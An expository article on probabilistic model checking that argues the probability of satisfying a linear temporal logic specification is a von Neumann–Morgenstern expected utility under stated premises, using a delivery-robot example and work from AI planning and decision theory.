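# The probability of satisfying a temporal-logic specification as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

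## Temporal-logic requirements, policies and expected utility

Probabilistic model checking is a method for calculating how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to communication protocols that lose messages, hardware whose parts fail, and robots whose actions sometimes fail. They usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and every complete run of the system either satisfies the formula or violates it. When the designer can influence how the system acts, the standard procedure is to score each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and to choose the policy with the highest score.

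In decision theory, the study of what makes preferences and choices coherent, the standard score for a risky option is its expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and the expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the option makes each outcome. If every run that satisfies the requirement has utility 1 and every run that violates it has utility 0, a policy's expected utility equals its probability of satisfying the requirement. This takes one line of arithmetic to show, but it is less clear what an engineer commits to by accepting it. A utility represents someone's preferences among gambles, and an engineer who writes down a requirement rarely has any gambles in mind.

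### Models, traces and policies

A Markov chain, the simplest model of a random system, consists of a set of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives an example with three states. The chain moves from a start state to a working state with probability 1. From there it returns to the start with probability 0.7 or moves to a success state with probability 0.3. From the success state it stays put or returns to the start, with probability 0.5 each. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so the probability that a run begins with the sequence start, working, success, start is 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

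A Markov decision process adds choice to a Markov chain. In each state an agent picks one of the available actions, which determines the probabilities of the next states. In the tutorial's example, a system has a task to carry out. A safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start to try again. A risky procedure finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in complete failure, from which only a reset can restart the system. The choices in such a model can be a designer's, but Forejt and colleagues point out that they can also represent an unknown environment, the order in which concurrent processes take their turns, or details that the modeller has left open.

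Each state is labeled with the basic facts that hold there, such as "finished" or "failed". A trace is the sequence of labels from one complete run of the system, which may be finite or infinite. A formula about traces therefore cannot depend on anything the labels leave out, such as the energy a run uses.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, after every history. It is also called an adversary, strategy or scheduler in the verification literature. Some policies depend only on the current state. Others need memory, such as the tutorial's example, which takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6 on the first attempt, and the safe one on every later attempt. Fixing a policy removes all choice and turns the decision process into a Markov chain, so each policy determines a probability distribution over traces.

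### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to the study of programs in the late 1970s, is a language for statements about one trace. Its formulas are built from the basic facts with "not", "and" and two operators that concern time, "next" and "until". "Next p" holds at a step if p holds at the following step. "p until q" holds at a step if q holds then or at some later step, and p holds from the current step up to but not including the one where q holds. "Eventually p", written F p, is short for "true until p" and means that p holds now or at some later step. "Always p", written G p, is short for "not eventually not p".

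The formula G(request → F reply) means "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a reply". A trace without any requests satisfies it. So does a trace in which each reply comes a million steps after its request, since "eventually" sets no deadline. A trace with one unanswered request among thousands violates it just as much as a trace in which all of them go unanswered.

The operators nest, so short formulas can describe quite elaborate behaviour. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) specify a task in which a robot arm must forever move a cube back and forth between two positions and never carry it to either of two others. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) notes that LTL can express reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, sequences of conditional tasks and periodic tasks.

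The usual definitions cover only infinite traces, but real runs stop. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) treats a run that stops as one that stays in its final state forever. A delivery that ends after forty steps then has a truth value for every formula.

### The satisfaction probability

Fix a model, a policy π and a formula φ. Cloete and colleagues define the satisfaction probability as an expected value:

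P(π ⊨ φ) = E[ 1(τ ⊨ φ) ]

Here τ is a random trace that the policy produces in the model, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The indicator function 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If satisfying traces have total probability p, the indicator's average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Suppose the requirement in the tutorial's task is "not failed until finished", and a policy chooses the safe procedure with probability 0.6 and the risky one with probability 0.4 on the first attempt, then always plays safe. On the first attempt, the safe branch finishes the task with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and returns the system to the start with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The risky branch finishes with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and fails with probability 0.20. After a return to the start, repeated safe attempts eventually succeed with probability 1, so the policy's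 satisfaction probability is 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.80. The satisfaction probability is 1 for the policy that always plays safe and 0.5 for the policy that always takes the risk.

A single infinite trace usually has probability zero. In the three-state chain, for example, the run that cycles through start, working and success forever has probability 0, because each lap multiplies its probability by 0.15. The model therefore assigns probabilities to sets of runs. The set of all runs that share a given opening has the product of the transition probabilities along that opening as its probability, and this assignment extends in exactly one way to a large family of further sets. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis report that Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, showed that the traces satisfying any LTL formula form a set in this family, whatever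 the policy. The satisfaction probability therefore always exists.

A designer who controls the choices looks for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, while a verifier who does not control them looks for the worst case, the lowest satisfaction probability under any policy.

### How a model checker computes it

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and returns the answer. It cannot check the traces one by one because there are infinitely many, so it needs a finite record of whether each trace is on course to satisfy the formula.

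An automaton keeps that record. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, showed that for any temporal formula one can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton has a finite number of positions and moves between them as it reads each step's labels. For the formula "always, if a then eventually b", Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, use an automaton that is in its home position when no b is outstanding. An a without a b moves it away from home, and the next b moves it back. The automaton accepts a trace if it visits the home position infinitely often. If a trace contains an a with no b at or after it, the automaton never returns home and rejects the trace.

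Next, the model checker combines the automaton with the model to form a product, in which each state pairs a state of the model with a position of the automaton. The probabilities come from the model, and the automaton moves along with each step. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this product construction as the de facto standard algorithm. It is straightforward only if the automaton has exactly one next position for each set of labels. Otherwise, a step of the model would not determine which pair comes next.

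The simplest automata on infinite traces, Büchi automata, accept a trace if some favoured position recurs for ever. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis note that those with a unique next position cover fewer requirements than those without. Verifiers get round this in two ways. Rabin automata keep the unique next position but use a richer test, which requires certain positions to recur for ever and certain others eventually to stop. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata confine the choice between next positions to a few special moves, which become extra actions for the policy. *PlatoLTL* and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) use this kind. In the latter, a policy on the product needs neither randomness nor memory. In the original model such a policy may need memory, which the automaton's position supplies.

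The product turns a question about infinite behaviour into a question about which states are reached. With probability 1, a finite Markov chain enters a set of states that it can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other, and then visits every state in that set infinitely often. Whether the automaton accepts the trace therefore depends only on which of these sets the run enters, so the satisfaction probability equals the probability of reaching an accepting one. In a model with choices, the corresponding objects are end components, parts of the model where a suitable policy can remain for ever. Every policy leads into end components with probability 1, a fact on which *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025) relies. The satisfaction probability can then be calculated by finding the accepting components and computing the probability of reaching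 them from the initial state, as *Controller synthesis method for multi-agent system based on temporal logic specification* (2025) sets out for a given controller.

What remains is school algebra. Suppose that a system attempts a task, and that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.85, leaves the system where it was with probability 0.10, and fails for good with probability 0.05. The requirement is "eventually success". Write x for the satisfaction probability from the state before an attempt. After a success the probability is 1, after a permanent failure it is 0, and after a repeat it is x again, so

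x = 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × x + 0.05 × 0 = 0.85 + 0.10x

Hence 0.90x = 0.85, and x is about 0.944. The system could repeat forever and never succeed, which would violate the requirement, but the probability of n repeats in a row is 0.10^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

A larger model has one such equation for each state, and computers can solve the system in time polynomial in its size. In practice they often approximate the solution instead. Substituting 0 for x on the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.85, and repeating the step with each result gives 0.935 and then 0.9435, approaching the solution from below. Starting from 1 gives 0.95, 0.945 and 0.9445, approaching it from above. In their experiments, Matsumoto and colleagues ask for lower and upper bounds of this kind that differ by no more than a set tolerance. When there are actions to choose from, each equation uses the one that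 gives the highest value. At the choice in the tutorial's task, with "not failed until finished" as the requirement, the equation is x = max(0.3 + 0.7x, 0.5). Its solution is 1, which the safe procedure attains.

The practical obstacle to computing the satisfaction probability is the number of states. For the formula "always, if a then eventually b", an a followed by a b has the same effect on the automaton as a b alone, so Matsumoto and colleagues can replace certain two-step passages in the model with single steps. Their example shrinks from six states to four, and on some benchmark problems the method makes the whole calculation up to 18 times faster. The shortened model has different traces from the original but exactly the same probability of satisfying that formula, so this probability does not reflect every difference between traces.

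### Origins and current use

In the early 1980s, researchers studying probabilistic programs asked only whether a program satisfied its specification with probability one. Vardi considered concurrent programs, which must satisfy the specification with probability one under every scheduler. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis later showed how to compute the exact probability for programs without nondeterministic choices, in time polynomial in the size of the program and exponential in the length of the formula. For concurrent programs, they gave an algorithm for the probability-one question that takes time quadratic in the program and doubly exponential in the formula, and proved that the general problem is complete for double exponential time. They found this somewhat reassuring because programs tend to be large and specifications short. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a separate logic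 from 1994, includes a bound such as "with probability at least 0.98" in the formula.

Reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted the probability of satisfying an LTL formula as their objective. Shao writes that most methods turn the formula into an automaton, build its product with the model of the environment, and then have to design a reward on the product that steers the learner towards the policy that maximises this probability. Cloete and colleagues do this for simulated robot arms and drones. Because a learner learns very little from a reward that arrives only when the whole task succeeds or fails, they add a signal for how close the robot is to its next subgoal. They choose a form for this signal that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the satisfaction probability remains the objective. They criticise rival methods that reward closeness in its own right, because those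 methods maximise average closeness instead. In their hardest environment, the signal and a new way of encoding the task raise success rates from near zero to between 75 and 97 per cent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Expected utility entered modern decision theory largely through the 1944 account by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered a person who has preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its prizes can themselves be lotteries. They took the probabilities as given, without considering how the person arrived at them.

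Four conditions, or axioms, constrain the preferences. The wording here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Continuity concerns three lotteries, A, B and C, ranked from worst to best. It requires a probability p at which the person is indifferent between having B for sure and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. However bad A is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking to get C instead of B.

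Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not reverse the person's preference between them. If B is at least as good as A, then "B with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many outcomes and the set of lotteries contains every mixture of its members. The person's preferences then satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u on the outcomes represents them, meaning that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery that gives each outcome o probability P(o) is the sum of P(o) × u(o) over all outcomes.

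This function is unique up to a choice of zero and unit. If u represents the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday destination likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If they have 1 and 5, Bangkok must have 4. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales, just as a temperature has the same relative position between freezing and boiling in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

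The order of the outcomes alone is not enough to rank lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying one is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

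Each policy in a Markov decision process gives a probability distribution over traces, so it is a lottery with traces as outcomes and probabilities supplied by the model. A designer can also mix two policies by choosing one at random before the run begins and then following it. The theorem in this form needs finitely many outcomes, whereas a model can have infinitely many traces, but in simple cases one can sort the traces into a few kinds and treat each kind as an outcome. The person's preferences determine the utility of each kind. A two-valued utility, with one value for all satisfying traces and a lower one for all violating traces, is one of many possibilities.

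### A delivery robot with two routes

For example, a robot that carries parcels across a building where people work might be required to deliver its parcel and never hit anything. This requirement is written G(not hit) and F(delivered), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". An automaton for the formula needs three states: still on the way, delivered without a collision, and violated. A collision moves the automaton permanently to the violated state. We assume that the robot parks after a delivery and stops after a collision, so every run ends in one of the last two states.

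The operator can choose between two policies. The short route runs through a narrow corridor and satisfies the requirement with probability 0.95. When it fails, the robot scrapes against a wall. The long route crosses a hall and satisfies the requirement with probability 0.99. When it fails, the robot injures a person. Sorted into three kinds of trace, the two policies are these lotteries:

| | Delivery, no collision | Scrape against a wall | Injury to a person |
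|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Over a thousand deliveries, the operator can expect about fifty scrapes on the short route or about ten injuries on the long one. A model checker given only the formula returns 0.95 for the short route and 0.99 for the long one, so it recommends the long route. These probabilities are also the routes' expected utilities for someone who assigns utility 1 to a clean delivery and 0 to both a scraped wall and an injured person.

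## Which preferences make satisfaction probability an expected utility

An operator who chooses the long route because 0.99 is more than 0.95 may never have thought about utilities. Preferences of a certain kind nevertheless lead to the values 1 and 0. The argument has four premises:

1. The operator judges a policy only by the probabilities that it gives to traces.
2. The operator's preferences among lotteries over traces satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms.
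3. Any two satisfying traces are equally good, and any two violating traces are equally bad.
4. Any satisfying trace is better than any violating trace.

The first premise is that two acts that yield the same lottery are equivalent. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, states that comparing acts reduces to comparing lotteries only if this holds. Suppose that one policy tosses a coin in the charging bay to choose between the two routes, and another tosses it at the door. If the labels do not record the toss, both policies give each trace the same probability, so the operator must be indifferent between them. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, require the set of outcomes to distinguish everything that the agent cares about and can affect. An operator who cares about battery use therefore does not satisfy the premise if the model's labels leave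 it out.

Independence is the most important axiom here. Denœux states it as an equivalence, so mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, preserves both strict preference and indifference. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives the usual defence. Someone who prefers lottery Q to lottery P must choose between them before a coin toss. Heads yields the chosen lottery, and tails yields a third lottery R. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so it seems reasonable to choose Q.

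### From the premises to the utility

Consider first the lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many traces. The vNM theorem supplies a utility u on traces whose expected value ranks these lotteries. A single trace counts as the lottery that yields it for certain, so indifference between two traces means that they have the same utility. By the third premise, all satisfying traces share one value and all violating traces share another. By the fourth, the satisfying value is higher. Write a for the violating value and b for the difference between the two:

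u(τ) = a + b × 1(τ ⊨ φ), with b > 0

The expected value of the indicator is the satisfaction probability, so the expected utility of a policy π is

E[u(τ)] = a + b × P(π ⊨ φ)

Since b is positive, one policy has a higher expected utility than another exactly when it has a higher satisfaction probability. Under the theorem, the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we can choose a = 0 and b = 1, which makes expected utility equal to satisfaction probability.

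Conversely, anyone who ranks all lotteries over traces by satisfaction probability satisfies all four premises. The ranking is complete and transitive because the order on probabilities is. If two policies have satisfaction probabilities p and q, mixing each with a third policy in the same proportion shrinks the gap between p and q but does not reverse it, so independence holds. Continuity holds because mixing a better and a worse lottery can produce any satisfaction probability between theirs. A lottery certain to yield a satisfying trace has satisfaction probability 1, and one certain to yield a violating trace has satisfaction probability 0, which gives the last two premises.

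### What each premise contributes

The axioms imply that the operator maximizes the expected value of some utility function, but they don't determine which one. An operator who assigns 1 to a clean delivery, 0.9 to a scraped wall and −10 to an injured person also satisfies them. The short route has expected utility 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, and the long route has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, so this operator chooses the short route. Only the premise that all violations are equally bad excludes these preferences, and whether an operator ought to accept that premise is a separate question.

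The premise that satisfying traces are better determines only the sign of b. A tester looking for faults may prefer violations. If the other premises still hold, b is negative, and the tester wants the policy with the lowest satisfaction probability.

Someone who treats all satisfying traces alike and all violating traces alike need not rank policies by satisfaction probability if their preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose they consider every policy with a satisfaction probability above 0.9 equally good and rank the rest by probability. They are then indifferent between a policy at 0.95 and one at 0.99. Now let a fair coin decide whether the chosen policy runs or the robot stays in its bay and fails to deliver. The probabilities fall to 0.475 and 0.495, and this person prefers the second. Mixing both policies with the same alternative has turned indifference into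 a preference, which violates the independence axiom.

Continuity is unnecessary for lotteries over finitely many traces. Let s be a satisfying trace and v a violating one. By independence, replacing every satisfying trace in a lottery with s and every violating trace with v leaves the lottery equally good, so a lottery with satisfaction probability p is as good as one that yields s with probability p and v otherwise. Two such lotteries with probabilities p > q differ only in that the first gives probability p − q to s where the second gives it to v, so by independence the first is better.

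Fishburn's test case for continuity is a choice between one dollar for certain and a gamble that pays two dollars unless a new penny lands heads on all n flips, in which case the person is executed. Someone who takes the certain dollar however large n is violates continuity. This kind of violation needs three grades of outcome, so it cannot arise with a pass/fail requirement, which has only two.

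### Lotteries over infinitely many traces

Fishburn's version of the theorem allows any number of possible outcomes but covers only lotteries that give probability 1 to some finite set of them. Policies often produce other lotteries. A system that has to repeat its task with probability 0.10 after each attempt may succeed on any attempt, so infinitely many traces have positive probability. If a robot patrols forever and turns left or right at random at every corner, each single trace has probability 0.

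For such lotteries, the four axioms are too weak to guarantee an expected utility. Fishburn shows this with preferences over points between 0 and 1, where points below one half have utility −1 and the rest have utility 1. He values a lottery by multiplying each single point's probability by its utility and summing the results. For a lottery over finitely many points, this is the expected utility. But a lottery spread evenly over the upper half gives each point probability 0, so its value is 0, although every point it can yield has utility 1. These preferences satisfy all four axioms. Someone with the same kind of preferences over traces would be indifferent between a random patrol that is certain to meet its requirement and a fair coin toss between a satisfying and a violating trace.

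Fishburn excludes them by adding a dominance axiom, also called a sure-thing condition. If a lottery is certain to yield an outcome at least as good as y, the lottery is at least as good as y, and if it is certain to yield an outcome no better than z, the lottery is no better than z. He presents this as a weak form of a postulate by the statistician Leonard Savage.

With dominance, the pass/fail case takes only a few lines. Let a policy have a satisfaction probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and call its lottery L. Split L into its distribution given that the trace satisfies the formula, L₁, and its distribution given that the trace violates it, L₀:

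L = p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀

Every trace that L₁ can yield is as good as s, so by dominance L₁ is at least as good as s and no better. By the same reasoning, L₀ is as good as v. We can then replace L₁ with s and L₀ with v by independence, so the policy is as good as a gamble that yields s with probability p and v otherwise. The policy's utility is therefore a + bp, as before.

This argument needs two further assumptions. The set of satisfying traces must have a probability, which Vardi proved for every LTL formula. The preferences must also cover L₁ and L₀, even if no policy produces them. In the task with a safe and a risky procedure, "the risky procedure, given that it succeeds" is a lottery over traces, but nobody can choose it.

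Utilities with many values need a longer proof, which approximates the expected value by finer and finer sums. Fishburn shows that the dominance axiom above is enough if probabilities are countably additive, as they are in a Markov decision process. Without countable additivity, he needs a stronger axiom, which compares a lottery's possible outcomes with another lottery rather than with a single outcome. He also assumes that, for each outcome, the set of better outcomes has a probability. The expected-utility formula then holds for every lottery in the collection.

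The utility in these theorems has to be bounded. If it had no upper limit, there would be traces with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lottery could give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each would add at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum would be infinite, although the theorem assigns the lottery a finite value. A two-valued utility is bounded, but one that subtracts a fixed amount for every collision in an endless run is not, since the total could fall without limit. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) traces the restriction in Savage's theory mainly to completeness, the requirement that a person can rank all lotteries, including those without a finite expected utility. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that allow unbounded utilities when every lottery under consideration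 has a finite expected utility.

*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) replaces dominance with a stronger form of continuity, under which preferences must respect limits of lotteries. This condition suits many problems in economics. But if traces count as close when they share a long opening, it fails for a requirement such as "eventually delivered", because traces with later and later deliveries converge to a trace with no delivery.

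### The converse theorem from AI planning

Researchers in AI planning reached the same utility by starting from goals rather than preferences. A classical planning program takes a description of the initial state, a formula for the goal and a set of actions with known effects, and looks for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. All plans that do so count as equally good. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 conferences on AI planning systems and found 67 papers that reported planning algorithms and made their definition of success clear. Of these, 55 used simple goal satisfaction.

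When actions have uncertain effects, the natural extension is to look for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. In a 1990 paper Haddawy and Hanks had asked which utilities make this the same as maximising expected utility, and in 1998 they restated the answer. They describe a plan as a probability distribution over "chronicles", which are complete histories of the world and correspond to traces. Their condition is that, for any two plans π₁ and π₂,

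if P(φ | π₁) > P(φ | π₂), then EU(π₁) > EU(π₂)

where EU is expected utility. Only two-valued utilities satisfy it, with a constant high value on chronicles that reach the goal and a constant low value on the others. Their goal concerns the state at the end of the plan, but the proof works for any division of traces into satisfying and violating ones.

Suppose that u satisfies the condition but gives two satisfying traces different values, with s₁ better than s₂. Let v be any violating trace. The condition, applied to plans that yield s₁ and v for certain, requires u(s₁) > u(v). Now compare a plan that yields s₂ for certain with one that yields s₁ with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. The former has satisfaction probability 1 and the latter 1 − ε, so the condition favours the former. The latter's expected utility is (1 − ε)u(s₁) + εu(v), which exceeds u(s₂) whenever

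ε < (u(s₁) − u(s₂)) / (u(s₁) − u(v))

The right-hand side is positive, so a small enough ε exists and u violates the condition. For example, suppose a delivery in two minutes has utility 1, a delivery in twenty minutes has utility 0.9, and no delivery has utility 0. A 95 per cent chance of the fast delivery and a 5 per cent chance of no delivery has expected utility 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 of a guaranteed slow delivery.

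A similar comparison shows that violating traces must have equal utilities. If v₁ had higher utility than v₂, a plan that yields a satisfying trace with probability ε and v₂ otherwise would have a higher satisfaction probability than a plan that always yields v₁, but a lower expected utility for small enough ε.

The condition concerns only plans whose probabilities differ, but its consequence also applies to plans with equal probabilities. An engineer might want to maximise the satisfaction probability first and use delivery time only to choose among policies with the same probability. By the theorem, no expected utility represents this preference. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but it violates continuity. Fast delivery for certain is better than slow delivery for certain, but any gamble between fast delivery and no delivery is worse, so no such gamble is exactly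 as good as slow delivery. Fishburn's 1970 book describes a result by Hausner (1954) that covers such cases. If independence holds for indifference as well as for strict preference, a list of utilities can represent preferences without continuity, where each later utility only breaks ties left by those before it.

Haddawy and Hanks's 1990 paper also dealt with utilities that are not exactly two-valued. According to Wellman and Doyle, it limited how much utility could vary among outcomes that satisfy the goal and among outcomes that don't. Suppose that satisfying traces have utilities between 0.9 and 1 and violating traces between 0 and 0.1. A policy with satisfaction probability p then has an expected utility between 0.9p and 0.1 + 0.9p. It is sure to be better than a policy with satisfaction probability q if 0.9p > 0.1 + 0.9q, that is, if p exceeds q by more than about 0.11. The two delivery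 routes' probabilities differ by only 0.04, so these limits don't determine which route is better. Wellman and Doyle object that, with competing objectives, variation in other features of the outcomes can exceed any fixed limit.

### The lotteries that the proof needs

The theorem depends heavily on the words "for any two plans". Its proof needs plans that yield a given trace for certain, and plans that yield a better trace except for an arbitrarily small probability of violation. A particular model may offer neither. In the delivery robot example, suppose that the operator assigns utility 1 to a clean delivery, 0.5 to a scrape and 0 to an injury. The short route has expected utility 0.975 and the long route 0.99. A mixture of the two falls in between and rises as the long route becomes more likely. This utility has three values, but it ranks every available policy exactly as the satisfaction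 probability does.

The operator's choices in this building therefore do not reveal a two-valued utility. The vNM theorem likewise requires that every lottery over finitely many outcomes be available for comparison, which Wakker calls a richness restriction. Fishburn uses all such lotteries partly for mathematical convenience and partly because simple gambles help in estimating utilities, but he admits that they "may correspond to no actual strategies". In practice, someone would have to ask the operator about hypothetical gambles, such as a choice between a certain scrape and a small chance of an injury.

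A single model can produce every finite lottery over the traces from its starting state if the agent can move from any state to any other and no move ever fails. Each trace then has a policy that produces it with certainty, and drawing a policy at random with suitable probabilities gives the lottery. The restriction also matters less to an engineer who applies the score to every building and every robot, because that engineer is committed to how the score ranks each pair of lotteries that some model could produce. The counterexample above depends on having only two routes.

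### Goals as partial preferences

Temporal logic removes one of the limitations that Haddawy and Hanks found in simple goals. They wanted to express deadlines, maintenance ("keep this true from noon to midnight") and prevention ("make this true without letting that become true in the meantime"). LTL can express prevention as "not that, until this". But a formula in a richer language still only divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. In another of their examples, delivering three tons of rocks to a depot is better than delivering two, and delivering less than two is useless. These outcomes need three different utilities, and a single formula can distinguish only two.

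Wellman and Doyle considered the two-valued utility as a definition of what it means to have a goal, and rejected it. They concede that two values can be nearly adequate in chess, where the right measure of a position during play is the probability of winning, as the statistician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s, though draws and the state of the match complicate even that case. Their main example is a monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas also differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, whether it slipped on a peel and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, so a monkey that attends only to the bananas will make poor choices, and the two-valued utility gives no way to identify them as poor.

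Wellman and Doyle propose instead that a proposition is a goal if any outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the outcome that differs only in that the proposition is false. This definition does not treat all satisfying outcomes as equal, but it leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. Whether a proposition is a goal also depends on how one divides outcomes into features. Wearing a raincoat is a goal for someone out in the rain but not for the same person indoors. It can become a goal in general if outcomes are described so that being indoors with a raincoat is never compared with being indoors without one. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone do not determine a unique choice.

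In *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013, originally 1994), Goldman and Boddy took these results to mean that a planner's goals do not translate into utilities without human help. They asked instead for any plan that reaches its goal with probability at least 1 − ε. In this they followed engineers of risky systems who set a bound on failure when they find a utility model infeasible or undesirable.

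## Whether the probability is a ranking or a measured scale

The long route satisfies the specification with probability 0.99 and the short route with probability 0.95, so the long route ranks higher. An operator can prefer the long route without valuing an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 exactly as much as an increase from 0.50 to 0.54, even though both are increases of 0.04.

### Scores that give the same order

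Suppose that one engineer scores policies by the satisfaction probability p, another by its logarithm, and another by its odds, p/(1 − p). Each score rises whenever p rises, so the three engineers always choose the same policy. They disagree only about the size of an improvement:

| Score | Gain from 0.50 to 0.54 | Gain from 0.95 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Logarithm | 0.077 | 0.041 |
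| Odds | 0.17 | 80 |

When traces either satisfy the specification or violate it, ranking policies by the satisfaction probability p does not require all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms. It is enough that an operator judges policies by their trace probabilities, treats traces of the same class as interchangeable, and prefers a higher chance of satisfaction.

Theories that reject expected utility can therefore agree with it here. In rank-dependent utility, a person weights probabilities before using them. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, give the formula for two prizes: the higher prize gets the weight w(p) and the lower one gets 1 − w(p). With utilities 1 and 0, the value of the lottery is simply w(p). If w is strictly increasing, this ranks lotteries exactly as p does. Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018), in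 *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, use the function

w(p) = exp(−0.5 × (−ln p)^0.9)

which turns a probability of 0.01 into a weight of about 0.14. It turns 0.95 into 0.966 and 0.99 into 0.992, so the long route stays ahead. Nobody could tell from pass/fail choices alone whether the operator weights probabilities in this way.

Conditional value-at-risk, a measure that banks and engineers use for rare large losses, agrees with p only weakly. At level δ it is roughly the average loss in the worst fraction δ of cases. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2020), in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define it for a random loss X as the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

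t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / δ

They apply such measures to quantities with many possible values, such as how far a system strays past a limit. For a pass/fail requirement, let the loss be 1 on a violating trace and 0 on a satisfying one, and let q be the probability of violation. Between t = 0 and t = 1 the expression is t + q(1 − t)/δ. This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end, either q/δ at t = 0 or 1 at t = 1. Values of t outside this range give larger results. The conditional value-at-risk is therefore the smaller of q/δ and 1.

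Suppose a policy's score is the fraction of its worst 5 per cent of runs that violate the requirement. A violation probability of 0.01 then scores 0.2, while 0.05 and 0.5 both score 1. Someone who minimises this score never strictly prefers the policy that is more likely to fail, but may be indifferent between a policy that fails in 5 per cent of its runs and one that fails in half its runs.

Some risk measures can rank a higher probability of violation as less risky. One that Safaoui and colleagues list, and criticise, adds a multiple of the variance to the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the multiple is 2, a violation probability of q scores q + 2q(1 − q). A violation probability of 0.8 then scores 1.12 and certain violation scores 1, so someone who minimises the score would choose certain violation.

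### Savage's bets on events

Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead of taking the probabilities as given. Harrison and colleagues credit him and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti with the idea of using bets to define and elicit a person's probabilities. Someone who would rather bet on event A than on event B for the same prize considers A more probable than B.

A choice between two policies has the same form, since each policy is a bet that its run will satisfy the formula, with a satisfying trace as the prize. The engineer reasons in the opposite direction, from the model's probabilities to a preference between the bets.

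Savage needed an axiom stating that a person's preference between bets on two events does not depend on the prizes. Someone who prefers betting on A to betting on B when a win pays ten pounds and a loss pays nothing must also prefer A when a win pays a house and a loss pays ten pounds, and likewise for any other pair of a better and a worse prize. Otherwise, the bets would not determine which event the person considers more probable.

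For the robot's operator, this means the route with the better chance of delivering a letter is also the better bet for delivering medicine. But the axiom compares bets with the same stakes, and the two routes have the same stakes only if a scrape and an injury are equally bad. So an operator who takes the short route to avoid injuries does not violate the axiom.

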